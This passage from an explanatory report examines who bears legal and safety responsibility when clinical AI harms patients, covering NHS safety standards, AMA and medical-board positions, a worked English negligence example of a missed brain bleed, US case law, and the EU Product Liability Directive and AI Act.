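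The supplier then gives its safety case and hazard log to a hospital. The hospital's clinical safety officer notices that the intensive care unit has a separate prescribing system, which the program cannot read, so if a doctor there stops the blood thinner, the program will not highlight the change. The hospital can connect the second system, ask a pharmacist to check these patients' summaries, or keep the software out of intensive care. It records the decision in its own hazard log and writes its own safety case. If a nurse later finds a wrong summary, the hospital should reassess the hazard and tell the supplier, because other hospitals may have the same gap.

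The supplier could not have found this fault alone because it did not know how the hospital's systems fitted together, and the hospital would have struggled to find it without knowing what the control depended on. Pairing the standards is therefore sensible. But a hazard log contains only hazards that someone has thought of, and no regulator has to approve either safety case before the software goes live. If the hospital files the supplier's documents without reading them, the intensive care problem may reach patients.

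In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that hospitals and family doctors were widely using AI scribes that did not meet NHS requirements, which include these two standards. The warning does not show how common non-compliance is with other software. NHS England has begun reviewing the standards, whose 2018 versions predate the use of language models in clinics.

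### The American Medical Association's proposal

In its issue brief of 29 October 2026, the AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and physicians, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they have little control over how others build and deploy it.

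Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy of seeking new laws (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The table compares the duties in the brief and the policy with those in England's standards.

| Party | England's standards | AMA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Keep a hazard log and make a safety case for the product | Disclose limitations and performance data, carry adequate liability insurance, and answer for harm from the product |
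| Deploying organisation | Keep a hazard log and make a safety case for its own use | Answer for harmful errors when it requires staff to use a particular product |
| Clinician | No separate safety case | Use the product as intended, with legal protection if it then injures a patient |

England's standards are meant to prevent harm, while most of the AMA's proposals are about who pays for it. Making suppliers pay could also prevent harm, because it gives them a reason to fix faults. However, rules about who pays don't help a hospital find out whether the software works with its prescribing systems.

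The AMA's policy gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify what went into it, so the AMA would direct the patient's claim at the supplier, and possibly at the health system if it required physicians to use the product. Since 2019, the AMA has also asked developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for the systems' own failures, as the maker of IDx-DR does. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

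The rule about required use will be hard to apply. A hospital could describe a triage system as optional but employ too few nurses to manage without it. A physician could then be unable to ignore the system on a busy night. A law based on this policy would need to define when a product is compulsory in practice.

The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the people who would be protected. Other groups would likewise prefer someone else to do more. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers and hospitals need each other to monitor a sepsis alarm, because the developer knows how the software works and the hospital knows which patients developed sepsis.

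### Whether the clinician should have the final responsibility

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took a stricter view in April 2024. Its policy holds doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm that results. They must apply their own judgement to the output and be ready to explain why they followed or rejected it.

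This conflicts with the AMA's position less than it seems. A medical board decides whether a doctor is fit to practise and has no power over a software company, whereas a court can divide compensation among several parties. A doctor could therefore have a professional duty to think about every output without having to pay for every error. According to Medical Economics, a speaker at one AMA panel told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and also called for mandatory transparency from developers.

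The larger disagreement is about whether clinicians can do what this responsibility requires. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, a safeguard known as a human in the loop. In the *BMJ*, David Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They point out that the same safeguard has to cover both regulated image-reading software and unregulated general-purpose chatbots, although clinicians know very different amounts about each.

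*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection about British law. A *liability sink* is someone who takes the legal blame for decisions they had little power to influence. The paper's example is software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make the doctor doubt a correct judgement. But NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

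They compare this with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The driver was formally responsible but had no time to act. The comparison fits an urgent alarm better than a discharge summary, which doctors can usually put aside until they have time to read it.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in a 2025 white paper that clinicians who find AI burdensome or fear the liability may switch it off. The society has a financial interest in limiting doctors' liability, and it wrote the paper with researchers from York and Bradford, the institutions behind the liability-sink article, so the two warnings are not independent. The concern is still plausible, and the AMA also reports that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

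There are good reasons to keep clinicians responsible for some of the decision. Only the clinician may know that the patient has stopped taking a drug, or would rather accept a small risk than have an operation. If clinicians had no responsibility for acting on AI advice, they would also have less reason to notice when it did not fit the patient. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) adds that real authority could otherwise pass from clinicians to opaque systems that companies designed for commercial reasons. She would move part of the burden of justification to those who design, approve and endorse AI, but keep the clinician legally accountable at the point of care.

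Making clinicians responsible for checking can improve it only where they are able to check. Junior clinicians in one experiment noticed about 16% of a language model's hallucinations and did no better when the stakes were higher, so the threat of a lawsuit may not raise that rate much. Fear of liability could also make care worse. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, an unnecessary biopsy is much less likely to lead to a claim than a missed cancer, so doctors would be pushed towards the biopsy even when their own judgement was better.

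Lawton and colleagues suggest changing what the software gives the doctor. In the diabetes example, the software could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The doctor would then be using familiar skills and would have a fairer share of the responsibility. But the prediction could be wrong, and it would usually be no easier for the doctor to check than a recommendation.

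One proposal is for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through insurance. If one reading in 100,000 led to a £1 million claim, the premium would need to be about £10 a reading before administrative costs. Patients could then be compensated without anyone arguing over who was to blame. Premiums would need to be higher for less accurate products, or their suppliers would have little financial reason to improve them.

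### A missed bleed

Suppose a woman goes to an English emergency department after hitting her head. An AI tool reads her scan and reports no bleeding. The supplier has validated the tool for this use in adults, and the hospital has tested it locally and lets doctors discharge patients when it reports no bleeding. The doctor examines her, finds nothing worrying and sends her home. The tool has missed a small bleed, which grows and leaves her disabled.

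She could sue for *negligence*, but she would have to show a failure to take reasonable care, not just an error. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Here, the validation, the local test and the hospital's policy would all help the doctor. National guidelines recommending the tool would help further, because courts treat compliance with guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable practice.

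A logical basis would still require considering how serious a missed bleed is. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands*, in which a court rejected expert support for a doctor who had not referred a patient for further investigation. Serious harm was unlikely, but it would be so grave that not making the referral was indefensible. If the woman had been vomiting and confused, a clear AI reading would probably not excuse sending her home without asking a radiologist.

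Under *vicarious liability*, the hospital normally pays if its doctor was negligent. The doctor therefore rarely pays, but the court must first find the doctor at fault, and that finding can damage a career. The woman could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it had trained nobody to use the tool. A fair assessment would consider the errors the hospital should have expected. If it scans 5,000 patients a year, 8% have a bleed and the tool misses 4% of those, about 16 patients a year will have a missed bleed. Relying on the tool might be reasonable if the doctors who used to read the scans at night missed more, but not if a radiologist was available to read them all.

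Under English law, she would also have to prove that the error more likely than not caused her disability. If 70% of patients with her kind of bleed recover fully after prompt surgery, she would probably succeed on this point and receive full compensation. If only 40% do, her claim for the disability would normally fail, even though the delay deprived her of a real chance of recovery.

Another route is *product liability*, which makes the producer responsible for harm from a defective product whether or not the producer was careless. The British rules come from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates most medical software. Lawton and colleagues explain that software on its own appears not to count as a product under the Act. The Act also tests whether a product was defective when the producer supplied it, which suits a pill better than software that changes with each update. A producer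 has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of these rules in 2025.

Even if the Act covered the tool, one missed bleed would not prove that it was defective. A tool whose supplier has disclosed that it misses 4% of bleeds may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The patient would be like someone who suffers a known side effect of a properly made drug. So if the doctor acted reasonably, the hospital chose sensibly and the product worked as described, a badly injured patient may get no compensation from the doctor, the hospital or the supplier.

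She might not find out which of these is true. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how a product works, suggesting a reasonable alternative design and proving that the AI caused the outcome. The companies and hospitals involved may also blame each other. Berz argues that existing law can help, because a court can draw an unfavourable conclusion about a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. A hospital that did not record the tool's version, input and output could therefore be in a weaker position than one that did.

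Finally, the contract between the hospital and the supplier may determine who bears the cost. Suppose a court awards the patient £3 million and finds the hospital and the supplier equally to blame. If their contract validly caps what the supplier owes the hospital at £250,000, the hospital bears £2.75 million instead of £1.5 million. The cap does not reduce what the patient is owed, but it leaves the hospital with the risk of faults that only the supplier can fix and gives the supplier less reason to fix them.

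### Outside the intended use, or despite a warning

If the patient is a ten-year-old boy and the supplier validated the tool only in adults, the doctor can no longer rely on that validation. Using the tool anyway is not automatically negligent. Doctors may likewise lawfully prescribe medicines outside their approved uses when good evidence supports it. A doctor who knew of sound research on children's scans might have a defence, but one who had not thought about the patient's age probably would not.

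The hospital's share of the blame would grow if it had set the software to read every scan, because the doctor would have seen the same clear result for a child as for an adult. The supplier would have a good defence if it had clearly excluded children, but a weaker one if its sales staff had recommended the tool for them. The supplier might also have to explain why software that receives the patient's date of birth did not reject the scan. Any promise in the contract to cover the hospital's losses would probably not apply, since suppliers usually limit such promises to approved uses.

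In another variation, the patient is an adult but moved during the scan, and the tool displays a warning that the result may be unreliable. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it. Reading the warning takes a few seconds and a missed bleed can kill, so it would be hard to defend a doctor who ignored a prominent warning.

The answer is less clear if the doctor could have seen the warning but missed it. It might have been in small grey text on a second screen, or the tool might have shown the same warning on half of all scans. A court would have to decide whether a reasonably competent doctor would have noticed it in those conditions. If the warning appeared only in a manual that the hospital never gave its staff, the hospital would be more to blame than the doctor.

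Suppliers have a legal incentive to warn about everything, because a warning can help their defence even if few people read it. Some of the Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews expected to stop reading such warnings. If the hospital's hazard log listed "doctor misses the image-quality warning" as a hazard but recorded no control, the patient could use the log as evidence that the hospital knew of the problem and did nothing. That might tempt a hospital to record less, although failing to look for an obvious hazard would also be hard to defend.

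### American courts

American patients can bring similar claims, though the law varies by state. In many states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. This rule makes less sense when an opaque model sometimes misses bleeds for unknown reasons, because the doctor is less able to understand the risk and act on it.

Federal approval can also limit patients' claims against manufacturers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims against makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review, which generally does not protect their makers in this way. A patient may therefore have a weaker claim over a more thoroughly reviewed product. That can be fair if the review prevents most harm,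 but it leaves the patient relying heavily on the regulator.

A family in Alabama brought a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the tool's developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, suppliers could avoid liability by requiring in their licences that clinicians review every output, even when they know clinicians have no time to do so. The decision binds only Alabama's courts, and courts in another state could give more weight to how doctors use the product in practice.

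Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was describing AI in general, so a court might decide differently about a doctor's use of a validated medical tool. Neither American nor English courts have established how far a doctor may rely on such a tool without a separate check, or when a doctor is negligent for overriding one that turns out to be right.

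Berz argues that a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to follow a machine that outperforms the average physician. She says a duty to use or follow AI arises only when an institution has validated and endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to make a judgement about the particular patient. This rule would protect doctors from having to obey an unexplained score, but it could also slow the use of a tool like IDx-DR, which gives a reliable result with almost no explanation.

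### The European Union

The European Union has changed its law to make claims against software suppliers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so for some years patients at the same hospital could have different rights depending on when the supplier released the software.

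If the missed bleed happened in Germany and the new rules applied, the patient would not have to prove that the supplier was careless. She would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** if she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
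- **Complexity:** if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.
- **Updates:** the supplier can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, as long as the update was within its control.
- **Shared fault:** the supplier cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the doctor was also at fault, though it may try to recover some of the money from the hospital.
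- **Contracts:** the supplier cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her.

The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a sepsis alarm on its own records, without the supplier's involvement, might take on a manufacturer's liability. A hospital that used the supplier's tuning tools would have a good argument that the change stayed within the supplier's control.

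A disclosed error rate could still make it harder for the patient to prove a defect, because a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice suggests how she might succeed. The case concerned pacemakers from a series with an abnormally high risk of failure, and the court held that every pacemaker in the series could be treated as defective without proof that the individual device had failed. If tests showed that one version of the tool missed 15% of bleeds instead of the 4% its supplier claimed, a patient could argue that every copy of that version was defective. No court has yet applied the new directive to medical AI, because the products it covers are not yet on the market.

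The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent body's assessment under device law. This covers most diagnostic software. For these systems, the supplier (the *provider* in the Act) must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and give users clear instructions that include the system's accuracy and limitations. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

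The hospital, or *deployer*, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This partly answers Toro-Tobon's objection, because a hospital cannot meet its duty by naming a clinician who cannot intervene in practice. But the Act does not specify how much time the clinician needs or how many errors they should be able to catch.

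These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. Amendments that the European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving most of the requirements for medical AI into medical device law, so the duties could change again before they take effect.

The AI Act does not decide whether a hospital or doctor must compensate a patient. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, which leaves negligence to national law. A patient could argue that a hospital was negligent because it breached its duties under the Act, for example by failing to train the doctors who oversaw the tool. National courts will have to decide how much weight to give such a breach.
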